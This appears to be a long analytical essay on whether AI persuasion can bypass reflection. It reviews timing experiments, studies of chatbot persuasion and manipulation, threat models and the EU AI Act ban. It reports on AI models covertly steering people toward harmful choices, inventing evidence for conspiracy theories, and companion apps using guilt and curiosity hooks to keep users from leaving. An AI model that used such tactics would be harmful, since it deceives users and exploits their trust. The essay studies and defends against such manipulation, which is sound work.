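Most actions that a persuader cares about take much longer than a key press. Suppose a woman sees an advertisement for £60 headphones on her phone. Within 300 milliseconds, the picture gives her a feeling of liking that makes her more likely to buy them. She pays 40 seconds after the advertisement appears.

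| Time | What happens | How she could still avoid buying |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.3 seconds | She begins to like the headphones | She has not yet done anything |
| 0.3–4 seconds | She reads the brand and the price, then taps the advertisement | Scroll past it |
| 4–18 seconds | She reads the description and adds the headphones to her basket | Remember that her old pair still works |
| 18–30 seconds | She sees the total with delivery | Decide that it costs too much |
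| 30–39.5 seconds | The payment screen asks her to confirm | Close the app |
| 39.5 seconds | She is about to move her finger | Respond to a stop signal, at almost the last possible moment |
| 39.7 seconds | Her finger starts to move | Perhaps pull it back |
| 40 seconds | She touches "Pay" | Cancel the order or return the headphones, if the shop allows it |

The last two intervals come from the pedal experiment: 200 milliseconds from the point of no return to the start of the movement, and about 300 milliseconds for the movement itself. She has 39.2 seconds between the early feeling and the point of no return, or 98% of the total. She could read about 157 words in that time at 240 words a minute, enough for a short review and the returns policy.

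The purchase also takes three separate taps. Even if Libet was right about how each tap begins, she would have three chances to veto the purchase, with many seconds between them to think.

Her early liking for the headphones may last through all 40 seconds and lead her to skim past a bad review. But that liking is one influence on a longer process, and she can still weigh it against the price or the condition of her old pair.

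A bank transfer may take several minutes if the sender has to enter the recipient's details, so a fraudster on the phone has to keep the story believable for that long. A voter who likes a candidate's face on a leaflet may have weeks to learn about the candidate's record. But a transfer or a vote can be harder to undo than a purchase. The fraudster may move the money on within minutes, and a voter cannot take back a ballot once it is in the box.

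### Why people may not use the time they have

A shopper who has 39 seconds to reconsider may not use them. Suppose 100 shoppers would reject the headphones if they stopped to think, and at each of five points in the purchase, one in ten of those remaining stops to think and decides not to buy. About 59 shoppers (100 × 0.9⁵) then buy the headphones. If a countdown clock reduces the proportion who stop at each point to one in fifty, about 90 buy. If a one-click button leaves only one of the five points, 90 buy even without the clock. Real shoppers differ, and someone who ignores a doubt at the first point may well ignore it at the next, so the later points may prevent fewer purchases than this calculation suggests.

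Habit can keep a person from noticing an urge, and the ability to veto it is then of little use. Libet wrote that when voluntary acts have become somewhat automatic, people can perform them without any conscious wish they could report. Someone who pays for everything with a thumbprint may confirm a purchase this way.

In the experiments on stopping, participants knew that a signal might come and what it meant. Even so, people sometimes fail to begin stopping, which Verbruggen and colleagues call a trigger failure. Raud and colleagues estimated that this happened on 1.3% of stop trials on average, but on almost 9% for one participant. A shopper usually gets no stop signal and has to think of a reason to stop without help. Tiredness or distraction probably makes the shopper less likely to think of one, however much time remains.

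Time pressure can cause mistakes and leave less time to correct them. When two participants in Resulaj and colleagues' study repeated the dot task more slowly, their first choices were more accurate and they changed their minds less often. A countdown clock, by contrast, pushes a shopper to decide faster. Resulaj and colleagues also suspected that people avoid reversals that take a lot of effort, and *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* reports that physical effort affects changes of mind. A website that hides its cancel button may discourage people from changing their minds for a similar reason, though pushing a handle is only roughly comparable to looking for a button.

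Compulsion is a more serious problem. Raud and colleagues note that stop-signal reaction times are slower in several conditions, including obsessive-compulsive disorder, attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder and drug abuse. But a delay of milliseconds can't explain why a gambler with a whole evening to reconsider keeps betting. The gambler may know all the reasons to stop and still go on, so more time may make little difference. A persuader who can identify people like this could do them great harm, even without an influence that acts before they are aware of it.

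A veto also helps only when doing nothing is safe. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* objects to Libet's account on the ground that acting rightly sometimes requires doing something, not just suppressing an urge. Similarly, a customer loses money by doing nothing when a free trial turns into a paid subscription.

Machines that act on early brain signals could leave a person no chance to stop. Blankertz and colleagues describe a system that detects a driver's intention to brake about 130 milliseconds early, which would shorten the stopping distance by 3.66 metres at 100 kilometres an hour. But the driver might be about to decide that steering round the obstacle is safer. They warn against triggering any critical action this way, because the person can no longer reconsider. A headset that placed orders as soon as it detected a readiness potential would have the same fault, and its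 design would make the fourth premise true.

People may also use the available time to defend their first reaction. In Resulaj and colleagues' model, a participant reverses a choice only if the evidence comes to favor the other option by some margin. This takes more contrary evidence than an undecided person would need to choose that option. Such caution is reasonable when the first choice rests on real evidence, but it also makes a choice based on a fake review harder to reverse. If Haidt is right that people look for reasons to support their moral intuitions, shoppers may do the same for headphones they already like. A sales chatbot could supply those reasons. When the woman types that her old pair still works, the chatbot has most of the 40 seconds to tell her why she should replace it.

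## How AI persuasion works when it is measured

According to the fifth premise, an AI can steer people before they reflect, and do so reliably across a whole population. Experiments with tens of thousands of people show that chatbots can change minds, often more effectively than humans with strong incentives to persuade. Whether these results support the premise depends on how the persuasion works and how many people resist it.

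### Chatbots against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Their four experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with a persuader. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers measured the persuader's effect as the difference between the groups' final ratings.

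The researchers tried to give the humans a good chance. Besides ordinary crowd workers, they recruited roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people from a four-round persuasion tournament, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The researchers also recruited professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations with members of the public.

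| Human persuaders | Number | Their average effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, while its other leads come from an analysis that pools three experiments. In the first experiment, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points. Before the second, 43 of them spent about eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the same AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims but were not significantly more persuasive. None of the 275 humans in these two experiments had an estimated effect as large as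 the AI's average.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children competed with an AI to raise more. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The money was real, though people may give away a pound they have just received more easily than their own savings.

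### Slowing the AI to human speed

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the AI's advantage came from its throughput, the amount of text or information a persuader delivers per unit of time. To test this, in the second experiment they made one version of the AI write replies about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them.

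| Persuader | Words per reply | Wait for the reply | Time to read it at 240 words a minute | Effect compared with full-speed AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 14 seconds | −6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 15 seconds | −4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 14 seconds | −4.2 |
| Full-speed AI | 294 | Under 1 second | 74 seconds | 0 |

Slowing the AI eliminated its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points with a margin of error of less than two points either way. Conversations with the slowed AI lasted about as many turns as those with the full-speed version, so the full-speed AI did not win simply by keeping people talking for more turns.

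The AI wrote its replies quickly, but people still had to read them, which weakens the argument that the AI wins because it is too fast for people. At the reading speed in the table, an average AI reply takes 74 seconds to read, about 147 times the half-second at issue in Libet's experiment. Someone who read twice as fast would still need 37 seconds.

The claims also came at a readable pace. The full-speed AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, or nearly six per reply, which is about one every 50 words or every 13 seconds of reading. A debater supplied about 34 words a minute, roughly a seventh of what a reader could take in, so the reader spent most of the conversation waiting. With the full-speed AI, the reader set the pace. The software ended a conversation only when someone had been inactive for four minutes, so a participant who took 74 seconds to read a reply still had more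 than two and a half minutes to think before answering.

Making many claims quickly may still weaken reflection in a more ordinary way. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to evaluate the claims and argue back. Someone who receives six claims at once may answer one and leave the other five unchallenged. But the exchange takes minutes and people can see it happening, so they can ask the chatbot to make one point at a time or look something up before they reply.

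The researchers shortened and delayed the AI's replies at the same time, so either change might account for most of the result. The number of claims can't explain everything. The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation, while the reported gain from coaching implies that the coached debaters made only about five. The two were equally persuasive, so the debaters must have been doing something else well.

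### How many opponents changed sides

Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups. This would be a remarkable result if a campaign could hold such conversations with every opponent of a policy. But the other 52% did not end up supporting the proposal, even though they faced a persuader that beat world champions.

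The AI was therefore not irresistible to people in general. The experiment can't rule out that it was irresistible to some of the 48%, because no group received a warning or a night to think before giving a final rating. Some of the people who switched sides may also have moved only from mild opposition to mild support.

Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants in 14 ways, for example by demographic traits and political views, and found that the AI significantly outperformed the human persuaders in 45 of the 49 resulting groups. But the AI can have a higher average effect in a group even if many people in it don't change their minds. The fifth premise is true only if the AI can persuade those people too.

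### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The instructions for the AI in the debater contest came from an earlier search for the best strategy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. They randomly gave the models one of eight prompts. A prompt to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on extended personal conversation.

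Across all the prompts, people changed their minds more when a model made more checkable claims, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. This may be because each claim adds a little, because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular reader, or because people take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Only the last explanation would involve little thought about the content of the claims.

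Information about the individual helped surprisingly little. The researchers gave some models a participant's starting opinion and reasons, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. On average, this personalisation added less than half a point. The result counts against the idea that data of this kind is the key to "hacking" a person, but the researchers did not give the models months of private messages or readings from the sensors in Rosenberg's AI glasses.

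People who chatted with a model changed their opinions 41% to 52% more than people who read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model. In a conversation, people can raise objections and get answers, but the chats also contained more text.

All of this concerns opinions, and actions seem to work differently, according to Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They asked 14,779 people in Britain to consider one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

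Giving information was not especially effective this time. In the second experiment, prompting the AI to give facts about the issue increased signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies tested. Prompting it to help people plan exactly how they would act increased signing by 21.2 points, and letting it mix all the methods increased signing by 23.7. How much people said they had learned predicted changes in their opinions but not whether the AI got them to sign.

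AI can therefore persuade people in ways other than supplying facts. But the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, and the AI mostly prompted them to act on that support. This can matter a great deal in politics, where many sympathisers never act. Still, prompting supporters to act is very different from making people act against their own judgment, and each signer had to complete several deliberate steps, with a chance to stop at each one.

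### Hidden goals and emotional tactics

In the debater study's contest over opinions, the AI had instructions to persuade by providing information, so the study can't show how well an AI would do if it hid its purpose, flattered people or frightened them. Other experiments have tested some of these methods.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people imaginary choices about purchases or personal conflicts. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that would make the buyer dependent on it. Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three AI assistants and rated them again. The first assistant was meant to help, and the second was meant to covertly promote a harmful option. The third had the same hidden aim as the second, plus a set of established psychological tactics,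 including guilt trips, charm and false urgency.

Adding tactics to the hidden aim made no clear difference to how often people switched to a harmful option. In the financial cases, people switched 61% of the time when the assistant had only the hidden aim, 60% when it also used the tactics, and 28% with the helpful assistant (the paper's abstract gives 36%). In the emotional cases, the figures were 42%, 42% and 13%. Most participants called the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial cases, more participants mentioned signs of a hidden motive when the assistant used tactics than when it did not.

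These are large effects, and they came from influence that many people failed to notice. The choices were hypothetical, though, so bad ones had no real consequences. The comparison was with an assistant that gave good advice, so part of the gap reflects how much good advice helps. Sabour and colleagues also did not test whether the effect would persist if people were warned about the hidden aim.

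*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from Google DeepMind, reached a similar conclusion about tactics. It tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, investment and health. Some participants read cards that favoured one side. Others chatted with a model that had a covert goal, and for half of them the researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques. In the policy conversations, the model used these techniques in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when not told to.

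Both versions changed opinions about policy more than the cards did, but the version that manipulated more often was not significantly more effective. There was less change in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have tried guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. Explicit manipulation helped on some measures for investment and health, but on one health measure the model with only a covert goal did worse than the cards. These results are too uneven for an AI that persuades reliably across people and subjects.

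### Keeping people after they say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners, and most earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what such apps do when a user tries to leave. After short conversations in which another AI played the user, they sent 1,200 farewells to six popular apps. Five apps used emotional pressure in an average of 37% of replies, from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, used none.

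The researchers then tested these replies on 1,161 people, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six responses.

| The companion's reply to a goodbye | Average time people stayed |
|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds |
| A claim to need the user | 42 seconds |
| A complaint that the user was leaving early | 43 seconds |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds |
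| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds |

This is a good example of well-timed influence, because the message arrives just as someone is about to act. The app can find that moment without a brain recording because the user announces it. The most effective reply, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", takes a few seconds to read and works by making people curious. Anger also kept people typing, often to complain. De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that enjoyment or guilt kept people there.

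The replies delayed people more than they changed their minds. The researchers examined 250 conversations in which people had written back, and in about 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. An extra 82 seconds is a short delay on one evening, but a companion app can cause it every night.

The participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. In a further experiment, the hint kept people chatting about as well after five minutes as after 15, so its effect doesn't depend on a bond. Guilt might work much better on someone who has confided in the same companion for a year. The lack of evidence on such users is probably the most important gap, since they may also find it hardest to leave.

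### How the effects wear off

A correction should fail to undo an irresistible influence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by an average of 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it.

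The people the AI had misled then learned of the deception and had a second conversation, in which an AI rebutted the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to about six points below where it had started. In another of the experiments, one participant was initially 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour. This person's confidence rose to 99% after the AI supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction.

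If the experiment had stopped when the participant reached 99%, that person would have looked like a helpless victim. However, the correction came immediately, addressed the specific claims, and included an admission that the AI had lied. Few people who meet a dishonest chatbot outside a laboratory will get a correction this good. Some participants were also much easier to persuade than others. The gap between the effects of arguing for and against a theory was about 17 points in the quarter of participants who were hardest to persuade and 39 in the quarter who were easiest. People who trusted AI more changed their views more, while frequent users changed theirs less.

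In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had participants take a ten-question quiz for money while a persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Participants chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it, and 35% of the time when a human who earned money for success did. Participants who took the quiz alone chose wrong answers about 30% of the time, so the AI's deception added roughly 15 percentage points.

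Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, which would leave around four by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which the AI argued for the wrong answer. After people had stayed at least 80% confident of a right answer while the AI argued against it, they followed its advice 61% of the time instead of 73%. They did not become warier of human persuaders in the same way. Liu and colleagues infer that people had learned to discount an unreliable source. This is fairly easy with quiz questions, because people sometimes know the answer, but it would be harder to detect a chatbot that misled someone once after months of sound advice.

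Most of the change in political opinions also fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. Five to ten months after the debater contest, 2,782 of its participants rated the same proposals again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared when participants received a new bonus about four and a half months after the conversation.

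Nobody knows how much of this fading happens because people reconsider, perhaps after hearing the other side, and how much because they forget why the proposal had seemed attractive. Either way, the conversation did not settle their opinion permanently. It could still have affected their vote if they voted the following morning, though, and someone who talks to the same chatbot every week may never have five months in which to forget.

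### Influence through reasons, including bad ones

The chatbots that changed political opinions did not need to act before reflection began, as the timing argument assumes a persuader must. People read the chatbots' claims, had time to answer them, and changed their minds most when the chatbot gave them plenty to consider. This helps explain how AI persuasion can be strong without being irresistible, because people who change their minds in response to a new reason can change them back when they hear a better one.

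Reasoning protects people poorly when the reasons they are given are false. In the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied. People who think hard about an invented statistic may become more confident in the wrong conclusion, especially if they cannot check the statistic during the chat.

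An AI can also persuade people without lying. Costello and colleagues instructed a model to use only accurate information when arguing for a conspiracy theory. This reduced its effect by about two-thirds, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory. But it still raised belief in the theory by an average of 4.6 points, apparently by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. The algorithm that steered players by controlling their rewards misled them in much the same way.

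If a chatbot gives a car buyer a false figure for running costs, he could think about the purchase for a week and still choose the wrong car, because he would be using that figure in his calculations. Extra time would help him only if he used it to find the correct figure.

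## What threat models of AI manipulation should assume

Time to think protects people against some kinds of influence better than others, so a defence has to match the way an influence works. How an influence works depends largely on how long it takes. A threat model is an explicit account of who could cause a harm, by what means, against whom and under what conditions. The table outlines a threat model for each of four durations.

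| Duration | What the attacker needs | Strength of the evidence | Who is most exposed | Defence that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds: hidden or precisely timed stimuli | Control of a screen, sometimes a gaze tracker, and a person who is torn or already wants the product | Weak: the effects are small or disputed | Undecided people, and perhaps future wearers of AI glasses | A ban on hidden stimuli, with inspections of the software |
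| Seconds: urgency and one-click decisions | Control over when and how a person has to choose | Moderate: good for short delays in leaving an app, weaker for costly decisions | Tired or distracted people, habitual buyers, people with compulsions | A confirmation step, a forced pause, an easy way to cancel |
| Minutes: conversation | A capable chatbot with a one-sided or hidden aim | Strong: large average effects, though many people don't change their minds | People who trust AI and cannot check what it tells them | Disclosure of the chatbot's aim, and facts from an independent source |
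| Weeks or longer: trust, dependence and flattery | Repeated contact, and usually a memory of earlier conversations | Thin: plausible, but few direct measurements | Lonely people, children, older people whose thinking has declined | Regular contact with other people, and limits on designs that encourage dependence |

There is little evidence for either the fastest or the slowest attacks, but threat models should not treat them as equally unlikely. Researchers have looked for effects of hidden stimuli for decades and found little, whereas hardly anyone has run a controlled experiment on months of daily contact with a manipulative chatbot, which would be expensive and perhaps unethical. The evidence is strongest for attacks that take minutes, which also need no special equipment, so defenders with a limited budget should probably start with those.

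Threat models should assume that an AI system can manipulate people without anyone intending it. The European Commission's 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* point out that a system can learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples of them, or because people give it better ratings when it manipulates them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* adds that training a model on people's preferences can reward it for agreeing with them. A chatbot that spends every evening for a month praising someone's plan to quit their job could do real damage, even if its makers only wanted satisfied customers.

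An attack can also work over several timescales. A fraudulent companion app might spend weeks winning a user's trust, take ten minutes to explain an investment, and then announce that the offer closes in 60 seconds. Removing the countdown would help, but the user would still trust the app and believe its explanation.

### Pauses, cancellations and second opinions

Suppose 100 people agree to put their savings into a risky fund after talking to a chatbot. Fifty agree because of a countdown clock, and the other 50 because they believe a false figure for the fund's past returns. By the next morning, 40 of the hurried investors have lost interest, but only two of the misled investors have, because the other 48 still believe the false figure.

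If the 42 people who have changed their minds have a right to cancel and one in three uses it, 14 get out of the investment. If the fund instead has to wait until the next day and ask again before it takes any money, all 42 stay out by doing nothing, but some people who still want the fund will forget to confirm. Neither rule helps the 48 misled investors, who need the correct figure from a source that the chatbot doesn't control.

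Consumers in the European Union can cancel most online purchases within 14 days. Probably few do, because cancelling takes effort, the product may already be in use, and a misled buyer sees no reason to cancel. A cooling-off period after a purchase therefore protects less against impulse than an equally long pause before it, though it also interferes less with people who know what they want.

There is little direct evidence on pauses. A few minutes of waiting calmed people who expected an electric shock, and most of AI's measured effect on political opinions had faded months later. Neither result shows how many people would abandon a purchase if they had to wait overnight. A pause may also do little good if the chatbot keeps sending messages, so a rule that requires a pause should probably require the seller to stay silent during it.

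The evidence for getting a second opinion is better. After an AI had talked people into a conspiracy theory, a second conversation more than reversed the effect. But that correction was unusually prompt and thorough, and ordinary second opinions may be much less useful. A friend who knows nothing about investment funds might share the buyer's excitement, and another chatbot might repeat the same false figure if it draws on the same source. A second opinion helps a misled person only if it supplies information that the first persuader left out or got wrong.

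### Warnings and tools that flag manipulation

People can also prepare before a persuader reaches them. A forewarning tells them that someone is about to try to influence them. Inoculation goes further and shows them a weak version of a misleading argument with a reply, so that they recognise the argument later. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites a meta-analysis by Banas and Rains that found such methods increased resistance to persuasion by about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. If opinion shifts have a standard deviation of 22 points on a 100-point scale, that is a difference of roughly 8 or 9 points.

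*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested a warning given during the conversation. The study asked 488 people in the United States to seek advice from a chatbot that secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, a tool that interrupted after the chatbot's third reply to say that the chatbot could be manipulative. DISARM then tagged each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could click a tag to see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

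On a scale from 0 to 100, people without the warning tool moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief that the chatbot was promoting. People with the tool moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. This is close to the test needed to show whether influence is irresistible, because both groups faced the same manipulative chatbot and only one received warnings. On average, most of the influence was resistible, but individual shifts in the warned group had a standard deviation of almost 23 points, so some people must have moved a long way despite the warnings.

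The experiment probably made the defence look stronger than it would be in practice. DISARM did not have to detect manipulation, because it had access to the chatbot's plan, which specified the next tactic. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched those of either researcher. The researchers had also instructed the chatbot to back off when a user resisted, which a determined fraudster would not do.

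Every chatbot in the study was manipulative, so the experiment could not show how often such tags would turn people against good advice. It also compared the whole tool with no tool, so most of the effect might have come from the initial notice. If so, a simple warning would work nearly as well and be much easier to build.

Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the unwarned group still moved 15 points. Labeling a chatbot as an AI therefore offers little protection by itself against a hidden aim. People need to know what the aim is and, ideally, who pays for the chatbot.

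Even in the group with warnings, about 40% of participants' messages showed no resistance, though this includes messages sent before the first warning. Participants disputed the chatbot's claims in 28% of messages and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. The researchers worry that a tool like DISARM could make people feel safe enough to keep talking to a chatbot they should leave.

### What the European Union has banned

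The best-known legal defence is Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act. It applies only when four conditions hold together:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
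4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

An AI system can impair people's decisions enough to break the law even if many of them would have resisted its influence after a warning or a night's sleep. The ban can also apply when nobody intended harm. The European Commission gives the example of a wellbeing chatbot that encourages users to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban can cover this chatbot if users can reasonably be expected to follow its advice and suffer serious health problems.

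The Commission also partly answers the worry that nobody can prove what a particular person would have done without a hidden influence. An authority can use scientific knowledge and the circumstances of the case to show that the system is likely to distort decisions, without having to show that it has already done so. The authority normally considers an average member of the group the system targets, but can look at particular individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised.

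The condition about significant harm excludes many cases. Authorities are to consider how severe, widespread and lasting the harm is, whether it can be undone, and how vulnerable the people affected are. A companion app that keeps someone chatting for an extra minute after they say goodbye one evening would probably not meet this condition. But the Commission says that even short, reversible effects can matter if they occur frequently, and it lists emotional dependence on a companion app as an example of potentially significant harm.

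Ordinary persuasion stays legal under the EU AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an AI system may appeal to people's emotions if it is open about what it is doing and gives accurate information. But EU courts have held that accurate information can still mislead consumers if a seller presents it in a distorting way. A chatbot that invents a figure by accident may fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users about such errors and taken reasonable precautions. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the conditions for the ban set a high threshold and that some are highly subjective.

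The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission's guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator. The highest fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026.

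On 2 December 2026, the EU AI Act's list of banned practices grew to include AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). It is less certain how vigorously authorities will pursue manipulation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act.

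### Too many conditions, or the wrong target?

In 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the text, Beltran de Heredia Ruiz objected to the ban's conditions. He argued that they left considerable room for intrusion into people's minds. In his view, the law has mostly dealt with the conscious mind and should now protect the rest of the mind, whether or not anyone could show harm.

A better argument for his conclusion starts from small effects on many people. An altered photograph that changed 20 votes in every 1,000 could decide an election, yet it would be hard to say that any of those 20 voters had suffered significant harm. The Commission's guidelines count the number of people affected and mention harm to society, but they say that the effects on individuals should always be material and significant. That condition works well for fraud but may miss manipulation that is harmful mainly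 because of its combined effect on many people.

An unconditional ban is difficult because it is hard to decide what counts as conditioning below awareness. The guidelines already interpret "subliminal" broadly, to include influences that people see without noticing how they work or what effect they have. On that reading, an app that puts a profitable wine second on its list might be using a subliminal technique. The harm condition keeps such cases legal. Without it, authorities could treat much ordinary design as illegal, or would have to choose which cases to ignore.

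A narrower version would avoid this problem. EU media law already prohibits subliminal techniques in advertising, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes. Lawmakers could likewise ban AI systems from using any stimulus too brief or faint for a person to perceive, whether or not it causes harm. Honest businesses would lose almost nothing, though the public would not gain much, at least for now, because such stimuli have little effect.

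Other critics thought the draft law targeted the wrong methods. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, cites a meta-analysis that found only a small and statistically insignificant effect of subliminal stimuli. The essay focuses more on recommendation systems that learn what keeps people on a platform and gradually change what those people want. It recommends that the law cover manipulation people can perceive, regulate experiments that change users' behaviour without their consent, and require audits of designs that waste people's time.

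The European Parliament gave these critics part of what they wanted by adding manipulative and deceptive techniques to the first proposal, which had covered only subliminal ones. The essay also proposed recognising harm to a person's time and autonomy. The guidelines treat autonomy as something the ban protects, but the main kinds of harm they list are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Hours lost to an app may therefore count only if they lead to one of these harms, such as anxiety or debt.

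The law also leaves a gap in its protection of lonely people. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems from exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It covers an AI toy that rewards a child for climbing furniture, or a scam aimed at older people with cognitive decline. The Commission says that loneliness does not qualify, because anyone can experience it. A lonely adult with a manipulative companion app would therefore have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), which may still apply but has a stricter test of impaired decision-making.

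On present evidence, the critics of the emphasis on subliminal methods have the stronger case about what to prioritize, because the measured effects of visible, misleading conversation are much larger than those of hidden stimuli. They do exaggerate in their essay when they say that "humans don't stand a chance" against a recommendation system, since even the most persuasive chatbots fail with many people.

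### What a faster attack would require

The strongest reason to take Beltran de Heredia Ruiz's concern seriously is that the equipment could improve. *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* (Elizalde Carranza, 2025) reviews devices that record or change brain activity. Companies already sell headbands that record electrical activity from the scalp and give the wearer advice on sleep or concentration. Other systems respond to what they detect, such as one that turns on a car's stereo and chooses the music when a driver's brain signals suggest a loss of attention.

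Devices that stimulate the brain are a more radical possibility than hidden words, because they can act directly on brain cells without any message. In one experiment, researchers aimed ultrasound at the brains of macaque monkeys from outside the skull and influenced which of two targets the monkeys chose. Another group activated brain cells in mice that had previously been active when the animals saw a certain image, and the mice drank as though they were seeing it. Warning people to watch for hidden messages would not protect them against such a technique.

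These experiments are a long way from controlling what a person buys. A monkey choosing between two targets has little reason to prefer either, which makes its choice more like an arbitrary button press than a decision about a pension. To make the fastest attack work on people in daily life, someone would have to build all of the following:

1. A comfortable sensor that can detect which way a person is leaning on a single occasion, while they walk, talk and move their eyes.
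2. A model that can tell from this signal what the person is choosing between, and what would change the choice.
3. A display or stimulator that can respond within a few hundred milliseconds.
4. An effect strong enough to last until the person acts, and to survive any second thoughts before then.

Better sensors wouldn't necessarily help meet the other requirements. Elizalde Carranza cites a system that turned the brain signals of people who had lost their speech into words with up to 97% accuracy. But these systems use implanted electrodes and decode words that a person is trying to say. A leaning that the person hasn't noticed is much harder to detect. The last requirement may be the hardest to meet, since people can often stop or reverse what they have started.

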